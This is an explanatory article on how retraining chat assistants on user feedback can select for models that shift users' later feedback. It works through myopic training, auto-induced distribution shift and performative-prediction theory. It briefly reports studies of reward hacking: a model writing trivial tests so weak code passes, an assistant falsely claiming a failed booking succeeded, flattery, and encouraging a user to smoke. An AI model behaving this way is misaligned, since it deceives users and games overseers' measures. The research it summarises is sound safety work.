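# Retraining on user feedback as a process that selects for influence on future feedback

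## Short-sighted training inside a repeated release cycle

Companies that run AI chat assistants usually release a version, record how people react to it, train the next version partly on those reactions, then release that version and repeat the process. This loop is the deployment-retraining cycle.

An assistant's answers can change what its users ask for, what they like and whether they come back, and the same users then supply the feedback that shapes the next version. A developer can train every version so that it gets no credit for these later effects. But if versions that make their users easier to please tend to score better, and developers keep the higher-scoring versions, then repeating the cycle could select for influence on users even though no single training run does.

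### Loss, reward and user feedback

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a *loss*, which measures error, or raise a *reward*, which measures success. For example, a language model learning to predict text has a large loss when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model tries an output and receives a reward for it, and training then updates the parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more likely.

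Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of chat assistants get much of the training reward from human judgments. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward.

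User feedback, such as a thumbs up, a choice between two answers, or a copied draft, comes from customers instead of annotators. According to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), this feedback is cheap and plentiful, arises in real use, and may represent users better than a hired panel does. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that providers have a commercial reason to want satisfied users. Users don't have to press a button to give feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains on raw conversations and treats the user's next message as evidence about the answer before it.

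### Why short-sightedness looks like a defence

An output can pay off now or later. Reinforcement learning weighs the two with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the learner's target is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. With γ = 0 everything after r₀ drops out. That is myopic training: it credits an output only with the immediate reaction to it, never with later effects.

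Chat training is largely short-sighted by default. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, describes the standard setup as treating one prompt and one answer as a complete episode. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on the answer. Implementations usually set the discount γ to 1, but that discount applies to the pieces of text within one answer, and the horizon still ends where the answer ends. Training on long tasks or whole conversations extends the horizon over many steps, but normally not past the end of the task or into the next release.

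Myopic training is proposed as a safety measure against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes hacks that take one step from hacks that require at least two, neither of which is enough alone. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that was graded by those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, so that poor code passed. Myopic training gave the test-writing step no credit for the later grade. The myopic model also found the trick during training but did not learn to repeat it. Its code did better on a separate set of good tests, although its measured reward was lower.

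They also prove that, when choosing an action, an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a myopic learner has an incentive to control only the present state and reward. This makes myopic training appealing when feedback comes from a user instead of the tests. One answer might make a person more dependent on the assistant, and so more generous with ratings next month, while another pleases equally today without that effect. Under myopic training, both earn the same reward, so the update does not favour the first. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) makes the same point about ratings of single actions. An action can still shift a user's future preferences, but the shift does not affect the reward for that action, so training does not optimise for it.

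Short-sighted training is a narrow defence. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, is rewarded immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot fix it. Short-sighted training also need not produce a short-sighted model, since a model might learn to care about later effects from another part of its training and act on that concern. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes "myopic training" from "myopic cognition" for this reason. The release cycle adds a further problem that would remain even if every model were completely short-sighted, because the cycle is a second process surrounding the training and setting γ = 0 within the training does not affect it.

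### One turn of the cycle

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It published the account after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. One turn of the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. Developers take a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers.
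2. They run reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, a mixture of reward signals rates the answers (are they correct, helpful, safe, do users like them), and updates favour the higher-rated ones.
3. They test many small changes to this training separately and combine a selection of them into one candidate.
4. They run the candidate through fixed sets of test questions and safety checks, and in-house experts spend time talking to it.
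5. They give it to a small number of users in an A/B test, a trial in which randomly chosen groups receive different versions. The company compares thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
6. They decide whether to launch.
7. After the launch they watch how people use it, and they either keep it or return to the previous version. The reactions they collect can feed the reward signals for the next update.

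The inner loop is the ordinary training of one version, here fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An outer loop is any process that compares trained models and decides which to keep, copy or release. In OpenAI's procedure, an outer loop may act when developers choose which small changes to combine, screen candidates with test questions and experts, run the A/B test, decide whether to launch, or roll back a release. Developers may also save several snapshots of a model during training and pick one. Williams and colleagues did this in their experiments, taking the snapshot with the highest reward, as they expect a developer would.

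Only some of these selection points can reward a candidate for changing its users. Fixed test questions are the same for every candidate, so a candidate cannot score better on them by having changed anyone. An A/B test measures each version on the people who have been talking to it, so if the test runs long enough for them to adapt, the result includes their adaptation.

The A/B test can also strongly affect the decision to release a model. Before the April 2025 update, results on the test questions looked good and trial users seemed to like the model, but some experts reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update and began rolling it back within days. The episode is weak evidence about long-run influence, because flattery pleases users immediately. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the inner loop could have learned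 to flatter from that signal without any comparison between versions.

### How a model changes its own data

What the users are doing here is an example of auto-induced distribution shift, a change in a model's future inputs or feedback that the model's own outputs cause. The term comes from work on recommendation systems. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop abstract by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, pointed out that machine learning usually assumes a fixed stream of data, although a recommender can alter its users' tastes or drive them away. The full paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), introduced the term. A crash predictor trained on summer data faces a distribution shift when it is used in snow, but the shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause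 the snow. The term does not imply that a shift is harmful. A collision alarm that works well causes one, because drivers who hear it crash less often.

The shift takes two forms:

- *Covariate shift* changes which inputs arrive, and in particular who uses the system. An outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and lose the moderates. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, its recommender appears to have improved.
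- *Concept shift* changes how a given user reacts to a given thing. Exposure to a false news story makes people rate it as more accurate afterwards, and presumably makes them more interested in similar stories.

A translation program makes the danger concrete. Say that users approve of 95 per cent of its translations of easy sentences and 40 per cent of its translations of hard ones, and that they send equal numbers of each. Its average approval is 67.5 per cent. Now let it botch the hard sentences so badly that approval there falls to 20 per cent. Users learn to break their thoughts into short, plain sentences, and soon nine in ten of the sentences they send are easy. Average approval rises to 87.5 per cent. The program is worse at hard sentences and no better at easy ones, and its score has gone up by 20 points. (This is covariate shift even if every user stays, because the sentences have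 changed. Had users simply got used to clumsy translations and begun to approve of them, it would be concept shift.)

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, describes a modern counterpart with two chat assistants. Every user first asks for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90 per cent of the time, but the first model's drafts are mostly bland and the second's mostly excellent. Users who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, such as a message about a sensitive problem at work, while those who get a bland one return with another routine request. The second model produces usable drafts for 70 per cent of difficult requests, compared with 30 per cent for the first, but it receives eight times as many of them. Over the two rounds the bland model scores about 87 per cent and the better model about 81, so a company that relies on its A/B test would release the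 bland one. The bland model can therefore win without any sabotage, because its drafts lead to fewer difficult requests. Li assumed the figures and the users' behaviour to show that this reversal can happen. How often it happens in practice is an open question.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues break the question of whether the translator had an incentive to botch the hard sentences into parts. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually engages in the behaviour.

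The translator has an incentive, worth 20 points, to botch sentences so that users send easier ones later. This incentive should be hidden from a myopic inner loop, because each botched sentence lowers approval immediately and the easier sentences arrive too late to count. It may be revealed to an outer loop that ranks several translators by their average approval after their users have adapted, because that average includes the gain. The incentive might still go unpursued, perhaps because no candidate happens to botch sentences in a way that teaches users anything, or because the candidates differ so much in ordinary quality that this decides every comparison. In some of the toy settings that Krueger and colleagues built, adding an outer loop to short-sighted learners was enough to bring out the hidden behaviour.

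This makes the evidence hard to interpret, since a model that does not influence its users may have had too little training to learn how. Hiding an incentive also does not forbid the behaviour. A model with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them as a by-product, and Krueger and colleagues would not want to rule that out. People change their minds when they meet good arguments, and an incentive to *preserve* everyone's current opinions would also be a problem in an assistant.

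### Gaming today's rating and changing tomorrow's

Gaming the current rating is easily confused with influencing future feedback. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, an assistant tried to book a ticket for a simulated user, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Over repeated rounds of training on the users' ratings, the model learned to report that the booking had gone through, which earned a good rating immediately. The false report earns that rating even if the user never returns, so myopic training offers no protection against it.

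Changing future ratings means altering the person, or the process that turns people's reactions into reward, so that later outputs score better. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls influence on how a reward function is trained or updated "feedback tampering". Making users dependent or less demanding is a mild form of this that acts on people. It improves later ratings only if the same users, or others they influenced, come back to give more feedback, and only a process that spans those later visits can reward it.

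Where the boundary falls depends on how much interaction the training counts as one episode. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, the user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the assistant successfully encourages it, the simulated user enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant has changed the user, but because the benefit arrives within the same conversation, ordinary training can reinforce the encouragement. Flattery can be rewarded both within a conversation and later, since it earns a thumbs up today and may also increase the user's appetite for flattery. We therefore can't tell from a model's flattery alone which of the two effects produced it.

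### Three outcomes

Suppose a company has run the cycle for several years, and its translator's users now send much simpler sentences than they used to. At least three histories could explain this change.

The first is *unselected drift*. The translator was always poor at hard sentences because they are difficult to translate, and users adjusted. The model caused this change, but neither training nor model selection favoured it for doing so. Such drift can go in any direction, including ones that lower the score.

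Another possibility is *settling at a self-consistent point*. Each version fits the sentences that the previous version's users sent. As these get easier, the model specialises in easy sentences and gets worse at the rest, which discourages users further. Eventually, the model that best fits the incoming sentences is the one already in service. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, call such retraining "greedy" because it ignores the value of trying things out to learn from them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies a simple case in which a language model trains repeatedly on a mix of real text and text written by earlier models, and finds that a relatively small amount of real text is enough to steady the process. Such a stable point need not be the best one available, and the cycle can reach it without ever comparing two versions.

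The remaining history is *selection for influence*. Several candidate translators affected their users differently, and the company compared them after those effects had set in. The ones that had nudged people towards easy sentences won because they had done so, though the company may not have noticed it was selecting for this. Observing simpler sentences isn't enough to distinguish this history from the other two, but an intervention could. If the company judged each candidate only on users whom that candidate had never influenced, nudging people would no longer give it an advantage, while drift and settling could continue.

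## Stable points and optimal points of repeated retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) defines the self-consistent points at which a release cycle can settle and shows when repeated retraining reaches one. It also defines a different target, the model that performs best once its own effect on the data is taken into account.

A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the thing it predicts. If a bank rates a customer as a poor risk, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If a navigation app sends every driver down the quick road, it congests that road. The bank's forecast is self-fulfilling and the app's is self-defeating, but both cause an auto-induced distribution shift.

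### The framework

Perdomo and colleagues replace the usual fixed distribution of data with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that appear once the model with parameters θ is in use. For a chat assistant, θ would be the model's weights and D(θ) the prompts and reactions that the company records while that version is live. The map itself never changes: releasing the same model twice produces the same data, whatever came in between. (Populations that remember earlier versions need a richer description.)

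Any evaluation now involves two models, the one that produced the data and the one under test. Write DPR(θ, φ) for the average loss of model φ on the data D(θ). Four definitions follow:

- The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on its own data: PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).
- *Repeated risk minimization* takes the current model θₜ and picks as θₜ₊₁ the φ that makes DPR(θₜ, φ) smallest.
- A model θ is *performatively stable* if no φ has a lower DPR(θ, φ) than θ itself.
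- A model θ is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest DPR(θ, θ) of all models.

A model is stable if no alternative performs better on the data that results from deploying that model. The test for optimality also accounts for how the data would change if each alternative were deployed instead.

### The biased coin

Their running example is small enough to work by hand. A coin carries a mark X, either +1 or −1. A model forecasts the chance of heads as ½ + θX, and the true chance is

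½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ measures the real connection between the mark and the coin, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. In this example, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between outcome and forecast.

The initial model, θ = 0, forecasts a 50 per cent chance of heads for every coin. Under that forecast, coins marked +1 land heads 70 per cent of the time, so the best fit to the data is θ = 0.2. Releasing the new forecast raises the true chance to 75 per cent, and the next two fits are 0.25 and 0.2625. Each round applies the rule θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. The sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε), about 0.267, and each round reduces the remaining distance by a factor of four. At the limit, the model forecasts a 76.7 per cent chance of heads for coins marked +1, which matches how often they land heads.

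To find the optimum, suppose a coin's true chance of heads is p and the forecast is f. The expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)², where the first term is the coin's own randomness and the second is the forecaster's mistake. Putting in the formulas for p and f gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = +1 | True chance | Loss from randomness | Loss from the mistake | Performative risk |
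|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |

The optimal model is miscalibrated, since heads comes up only 80 per cent of the time when it forecasts 90 per cent. It still has the lowest loss because exaggerating the coins' bias makes them more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the miscalibration increases it. When forecasts are self-defeating, the optimal model understates the bias instead, which again makes the coins more lopsided. With ε = −0.25, for example, the stable point is 0.16 and the optimum is 0.133.

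Suppose a company already has the optimal model in service and retrains it. The data show 80 per cent heads for coins marked +1, so the new fit is θ = 0.3. On those data, the new model's loss is 0.160, compared with 0.170 for the old one. After the release, the true chance of heads falls to 77.5 per cent and the new model's loss rises to 0.175. Another round raises the loss to 0.178, and it eventually settles at 0.179, even though each retraining improves the fit to the data available at the time.

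Plain retraining in this example works against influence. A model that exaggerated its forecasts would lose most of the exaggeration within a few rounds, because the procedure doesn't reward it for making the coins predictable. When ε is positive, the stable model still moves the coins (from 70 to 76.7 per cent), but as a side effect of forecasting without exaggeration.

### When retraining converges

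Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down under three assumptions.

- *Sensitivity.* If two models are a distance d apart in their parameters, their data are at most εd apart. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Smoothness.* The gradient of the loss, which is the push that an example gives to the parameters, changes by at most β times any change in the example or in the parameters.
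- *Strong convexity.* Seen as a function of the parameters, the loss is a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere, with no flat floor. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

Under these assumptions, retraining two models that are d apart yields two models at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

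Two models d apart produce data at most εd apart, and data that differ by εd change the average gradient by at most βεd. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, that change in the gradient moves its minimum, where retraining lands, by at most βεd/γ. For the coin, β and γ both equal 2, so the factor βε/γ is ε = 0.25, which matches the fourfold shrinking in the worked sequence.

Finding the exact minimum in each round is expensive, so they also study *repeated gradient descent*, which takes a single step downhill before each new release:

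θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average gradient of the loss at θₜ on the data D(θₜ)),

where η is the step size. The gradient passes through the loss but not through D, so the step treats the data as given, just as full retraining does. On the coin with η = 0.25, the model goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.1625 and 0.2016, heading more slowly for the same 0.267. The guarantee for this variant requires weaker feedback than the guarantee for full retraining. Perdomo and colleagues left open whether the two procedures really differ in this way or whether a better proof would close the gap.

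### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Each assumption has a counterexample. In the simplest one, which drops the sensitivity assumption, the outcome is 0 when the forecast θ is at least ½ and 1 when it is below ½. No stable point exists, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. The optimal forecast is ½, which is always off by ½, because every other forecast has a larger error.

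Retraining can also fail to converge when the sensitivity condition holds but ε is too large. If the outcome is 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error, each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. For ε = ½, θ converges to 2. For ε = 1, θ rises by one each round and there is no stable point. For ε = 2, starting from 0, θ goes to 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even when the feedback is tiny. Take the loss βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range and moves to the other end when y changes sign. However small ε is, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 from any start except 0, so it never reaches the stable point at 0. A non-smooth loss with a sharp enough kink produces the same kind of jumping.

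These are worst cases, so a real loop might settle even under conditions well outside the range where the mathematics guarantees it. In a credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues took the records of 18,357 borrowers and let each applicant adjust three features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer to the current model. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change these features only a little, and oscillated when they could change them a lot. Repeated gradient descent also converged when the feedback was weak, although none of its runs met the theorem's condition.

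### How far apart the two points can be

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between the two kinds of point. If changing an example by some amount changes its loss by at most L times that amount, then every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal point. The distinction therefore matters little when feedback is weak. The bound can be loose, though. For the coin with θ between 0 and 1, it is 0.5, half the available range, while the actual gap is 0.133.

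Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that the distance bound can also be uninformative. In their example the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ² and the population responds with z = εθ. One can read θ as how far a news feed leans to one side and z as how far its readers lean. The loss falls when both lean the same way and rises with the feed's own lean. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the readers follow three quarters of the way. Retraining fits the feed to its readers' current lean, so a feed that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then to 0.5625, and so on toward 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the worst model available. If θ is limited to the range from −1 to 1, every model is within 1 of the stable point, so the distance bound of 1.5 excludes none of them.

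In the example, the stable point is the worst one whenever ε exceeds γ/(2β), and retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β. Between these thresholds, a developer would see the models settle down and have no sign of trouble. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is bowl-shaped when ε is below γ/(2β), provided that releasing a blend of two models never produces worse data than mixing the two models' data would. For some simple kinds of response, such as an election forecast that shifts the final margin in proportion to its parameters, the risk can be bowl-shaped however strong the feedback is. When the risk has this shape, a developer who can estimate D could search for the optimum directly. They propose first learning how the population responds and then optimising against that estimate.

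They treat the gap as a failure of retraining, which it is for a bank trying to predict defaults. But performative risk measures only the deployer's loss. In the news-feed interpretation, the "optimal" feed is as extreme as the range allows and shifts its readers in the same direction, while the "worst" feed is neutral and influences nobody. If the loss stands for user dissatisfaction, closing the gap to the optimum can mean influencing users more.

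### Neural networks

Chat assistants are neural networks, and the loss of a neural network is not strongly convex (bowl-shaped) in its weights, so the convergence theorem does not cover them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by describing models by their predictions instead of their weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever network produces it. Describing models this way is also more realistic, because people react to what a model outputs, and two networks with different weights but identical outputs should produce identical reactions.

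Their condition for convergence is √(Cε)·M/γ < 1. Here γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the predictions, M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction, and C limits how much a release can change the weight given to different inputs. A real network cannot represent every function, so they prove a weaker result for networks. With squared error and 2√(Cε)·M/γ < 1, retraining comes close to a unique stable predictor. How close depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictor.

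In return, the result needs a stricter assumption about the data. They measure changes in the data with the χ² divergence, which is finite only if the two distributions cover the same cases. A release may therefore make some kinds of input rarer or more common, but it may not introduce a kind that never occurred before. This is a strong restriction for a chat assistant, whose users keep discovering new things to ask for. We can't simply go back to the earth mover's distance, because they construct a case in which retraining then alternates between two models forever.

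Mofakhami and colleagues tested the idea on the same credit data with a small two-layer network. Applicants the model was likely to reject swapped their easily changed features for those of a randomly chosen applicant. Retraining converged at the two settings where the theorem guarantees it. They think the stable network relied less on the features that applicants could easily change, since those had become noise. The theorem still assumes that each retraining finds the best possible fit, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

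### Strong feedback

Several papers from 2026 study the case where εβ/γ is above 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable point is then as hard, in general, as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Finding an optimal point is no easier, since even finding a model that no small change would improve is hard when people alter their features to suit a classifier. These are worst-case results, so a particular loop with strong feedback may still settle, but no known procedure is guaranteed to make every such loop settle quickly.

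*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the developer choose at random among several models and requires only that the mixture be stable on average, which is possible even when D jumps. The contrary outcome described earlier, 0 for forecasts of at least ½ and 1 for lower ones, is an example. If each retraining uses all the data gathered so far instead of only the latest batch, forecasts that start from 0 run 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach ½, which is also the optimum. Pooling old data with new, which a company might do only to have more data, can therefore settle a loop that would otherwise oscillate forever.

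According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the number of models that earlier methods had to deploy to find a nearly stable mixture grows as a power of the precision required. Deploying that many models is acceptable in a simulation but unworkable if each release takes a month.

Regularization, a penalty on large parameters, can also stabilize retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves that suitably regularized retraining converges to the direction of the part of the signal that does not depend on the model, even if the model's influence is far larger than that part. In the runaway example with outcome 1 + 2θ, adding a penalty of 3θ² to the squared loss means that each retraining replaces θ with (1 + 2θ)/4. The sequence now runs 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and converges to 0.5, which has the same sign as the fixed signal of 1. But the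 outcome at that point is 2, so the stable model's prediction is far too low. Models that change little from one release to the next are therefore no evidence that the models are accurate or that they have little effect on people.

Users also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) separates the changes in the data that the model causes from those it doesn't. Each retraining moves the model towards the current stable point, and the move is faster when the model causes a smaller share of the change. But the stable point also moves between rounds. Large outside changes can keep the model changing indefinitely, so a company whose model keeps changing with each retraining can't conclude that its own influence is the cause.

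### Estimating the loop from real releases

In principle, a developer can check stability with one model: release it, retrain on the resulting data and see whether the model changes. To check optimality, the developer would have to compare the model with every alternative, each on the data it would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives this as one reason why so much of the work aims for stability.

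They also found no real-world data set that records a distribution map. Building one would mean releasing many models to real people and recording how each model affected them, which is slow, expensive and possibly unethical. Researchers instead take an ordinary data set and add an invented rule for how people react, as in both credit experiments. The theory also assumes that people have finished reacting before the next retraining. Drivers may adjust to a navigation app within hours, but borrowers may take years to adjust to a lending rule. A company that retrains every few weeks may therefore never observe D(θ).

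A company also cannot determine a model's influence from that model's data alone. Suppose it has only the stable coin model's records, with forecasts of 76.7 per cent and heads 76.7 per cent of the time. These records fit a coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, but they fit equally well a coin with μ = 0.267 and ε = 0, which forecasts do not affect. To tell the two apart, the company needs outcomes under at least two different forecasts for the same kind of coin. It can get these by running two versions of the model side by side, which gives it information about influence that plain retraining does not.

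Even the stable point is harder to estimate than it looks. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, point out that the error in each trained model has two sources. One is the ordinary noise of a finite sample. The other is inherited: the previous model was slightly off, so it produced slightly different data, and the next model fits those. If retraining multiplies small deviations by a factor g, then the variance V of the estimate follows

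Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + Σ,

where Σ is the variance from one round's sample. With a roughly constant Σ, this levels off at Σ/(1 − g²). For the coin, where g = 0.25, the inherited part adds only about 7 per cent to the variance. With g = 0.9 the total would be more than five times Σ.

They simulated a lender whose interest rates drive away safer borrowers, and computed intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Under strong feedback, the interval from a single round of training contained the stable point in 4.43 per cent of runs. After twenty rounds, intervals that ignored the inherited error contained it in 92.11 per cent of runs, and intervals that included the error did so in 96.60 per cent. Most of the improvement came from retraining enough times to get near the stable point, and the rest came from correcting for inherited error.

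Gao and colleagues also tested a retraining loop with a language model. A small router program sent mathematics and common-sense questions to either a fast or a slow mode of a frozen Qwen model. For each question, the router drew five answers and trained on the mode that produced the highest-scoring one as the correct label. Since the router chose which modes to sample, it shaped its own training data. The loop settled with the slow mode handling 53 per cent of questions, up from 50, and average utility (correctness minus a small penalty for length) rose from 0.483 to 0.500. Near the stable point, retraining multiplied deviations by only about 0.07, so the feedback was very weak. The questions stayed the same throughout, and the loop contained no users for the router to change.

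## Why one retraining step ignores the model's influence on its data

In the biased-coin example, retraining led away from the optimal model, although each new fit lowered the loss on the data at hand. The gradient of the performative risk, the rate at which the risk changes as the parameters change, explains why. The parameters θ act in two places: they set the model's forecasts, and they affect the data on which those forecasts succeed or fail. The gradient is therefore a sum of two terms:

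- the *learning term* is the change in loss from altering the forecasts while the data stay fixed
- the *steering term* is the change in loss from altering the data while the forecasts stay fixed

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, separate the two terms and point out that repeated gradient descent follows only the learning term. Full retraining also follows only that term.

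For the coin, the learning term is 2(1 − ε)θ − 2μ and the steering term is −2εθ. With the earlier values, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, they come to:

| θ | Learning term | Steering term | Gradient of performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 0 | −0.133 | −0.133 |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

A negative gradient means that raising θ would lower the performative risk. Retraining stops at 0.267, where the learning term is zero but the steering term is still −0.133. Raising θ by 0.01 from there would increase the loss on the existing data by 0.0001, so retraining would not make this change. But if the company released the changed model, its loss would fall by about 0.0013, because the coins would become more lopsided. At the optimum the two terms cancel, so exaggerating slightly more would lose as much accuracy as it gained in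 predictability.

For a coin marked +1, the stable model's loss is 0.054 if the coin lands heads and 0.588 if it lands tails. Raising θ moves probability from tails to heads at a rate of 0.25, so the −0.133 comes from 0.25 × (0.054 − 0.588). The company's records contain both losses but not the 0.25, which describes how the coins would behave under a different model.

A model can do harm even when its training ignores the steering term. Izzo and colleagues simulated a seller who sets prices for five goods, where demand for each good falls as its price rises. If demand is held fixed, the highest permitted price always brings in the most money, so full retraining left every price at the maximum. The steering term is the only part of the gradient that accounts for customers buying less at high prices. A company that ignores its influence on people will not exploit it on purpose, but it will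 fail to notice when that influence does damage.

### Learning and steering

The names of the two terms come from Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, who make the same split for changes of any size. If model φ is in service and the company considers replacing it with θ, then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

DPR(φ, θ) is the candidate's loss on today's data, which a company lowers by *learning*, or fitting people as they are. The part in brackets is the further change in loss once people have reacted to the candidate, which a company lowers by *steering* them towards behaviour that suits the model. When the coin forecaster moves from the stable model to the optimal one, its loss on the current data rises from 0.179 to 0.197, but steering reduces the overall loss by 0.027, to 0.170.

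The steering part can be large even when nobody aims for it. In the first round of retraining the coin, from θ = 0 to θ = 0.2, the new model had a loss of 0.21 on the old data but 0.19 after release. The 0.02 improvement came from steering, which the procedure was not designed to seek and could not predict. Hardt and colleagues therefore distinguish companies by what they optimise. *Ex-ante* optimisation minimises the loss on historical data, as ordinary retraining does. *Ex-post* optimisation minimises the loss after release, and the methods they list for it include randomised experiments, A/B tests and explicit models of people's reactions. A video platform could use ex-post optimisation to reward creators for making consistent videos, whose audiences are easier to predict, or to recommend addictive material.

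The gain from steering users is also limited. Ex-post optimisation beats ex-ante optimisation by at most 4LP, where L measures how sharply the loss responds to a change in the data and P is the firm's performative power, the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions could cause. A firm that cannot change its users' data therefore gains nothing from steering. A firm that can change the data a lot may also gain nothing, because it's possible that none of those changes would lower its loss. Researchers have since tried to measure P on real platforms.

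A firm can use one model to influence outcomes and another to predict them. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses an institution that shows people one model and makes its decisions with another, such as a bank that publishes a simple credit score but relies on a private one. In the coin example, suppose the forecaster publicly announces that coins marked +1 are certain to land heads, which raises their true chance of heads to 82.5 per cent. The forecaster privately predicts 82.5 per cent and gets a loss of 0.144, compared with 0.170 for the best single model. The public exaggeration still changes the outcomes, but it no longer adds to the forecaster's loss, which is calculated from the private prediction.

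### Honest forecasts and stop-gradients

In deep-learning software, a *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing the gradient, even if it depends on the parameters. Retraining behaves as if a stop-gradient were applied to the data. In *Partial Agency* (2019), an essay on why learning systems so often optimise through some channels and not others, Demski treats this as closely related to myopia. Two later posts work out what a forecaster does with and without the stop-gradient.

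The first, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), by Treutlein and Hudson, considers a forecaster that states a probability p for an event, knowing that stating p will make the true probability f(p). A strictly proper scoring rule grades the forecast, which means that stating the true probability earns the highest expected score as long as the statement doesn't affect the event. A forecast is a *fixed point* if it equals the true probability that results from stating it, so that f(p) = p.

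When a forecast influences the outcome, the scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty. If several fixed points exist and the rule treats the two outcomes alike, a forecaster that maximises its score prefers the most extreme fixed point, because extreme outcomes are easier to predict. Even with only one fixed point, the forecast that scores best is generally not that point. Treutlein and Hudson compare the forecaster to a trader who already owns many contracts that pay out if an event happens. The trader may buy more at a small loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, and the price then no longer reflects the trader's real opinion.

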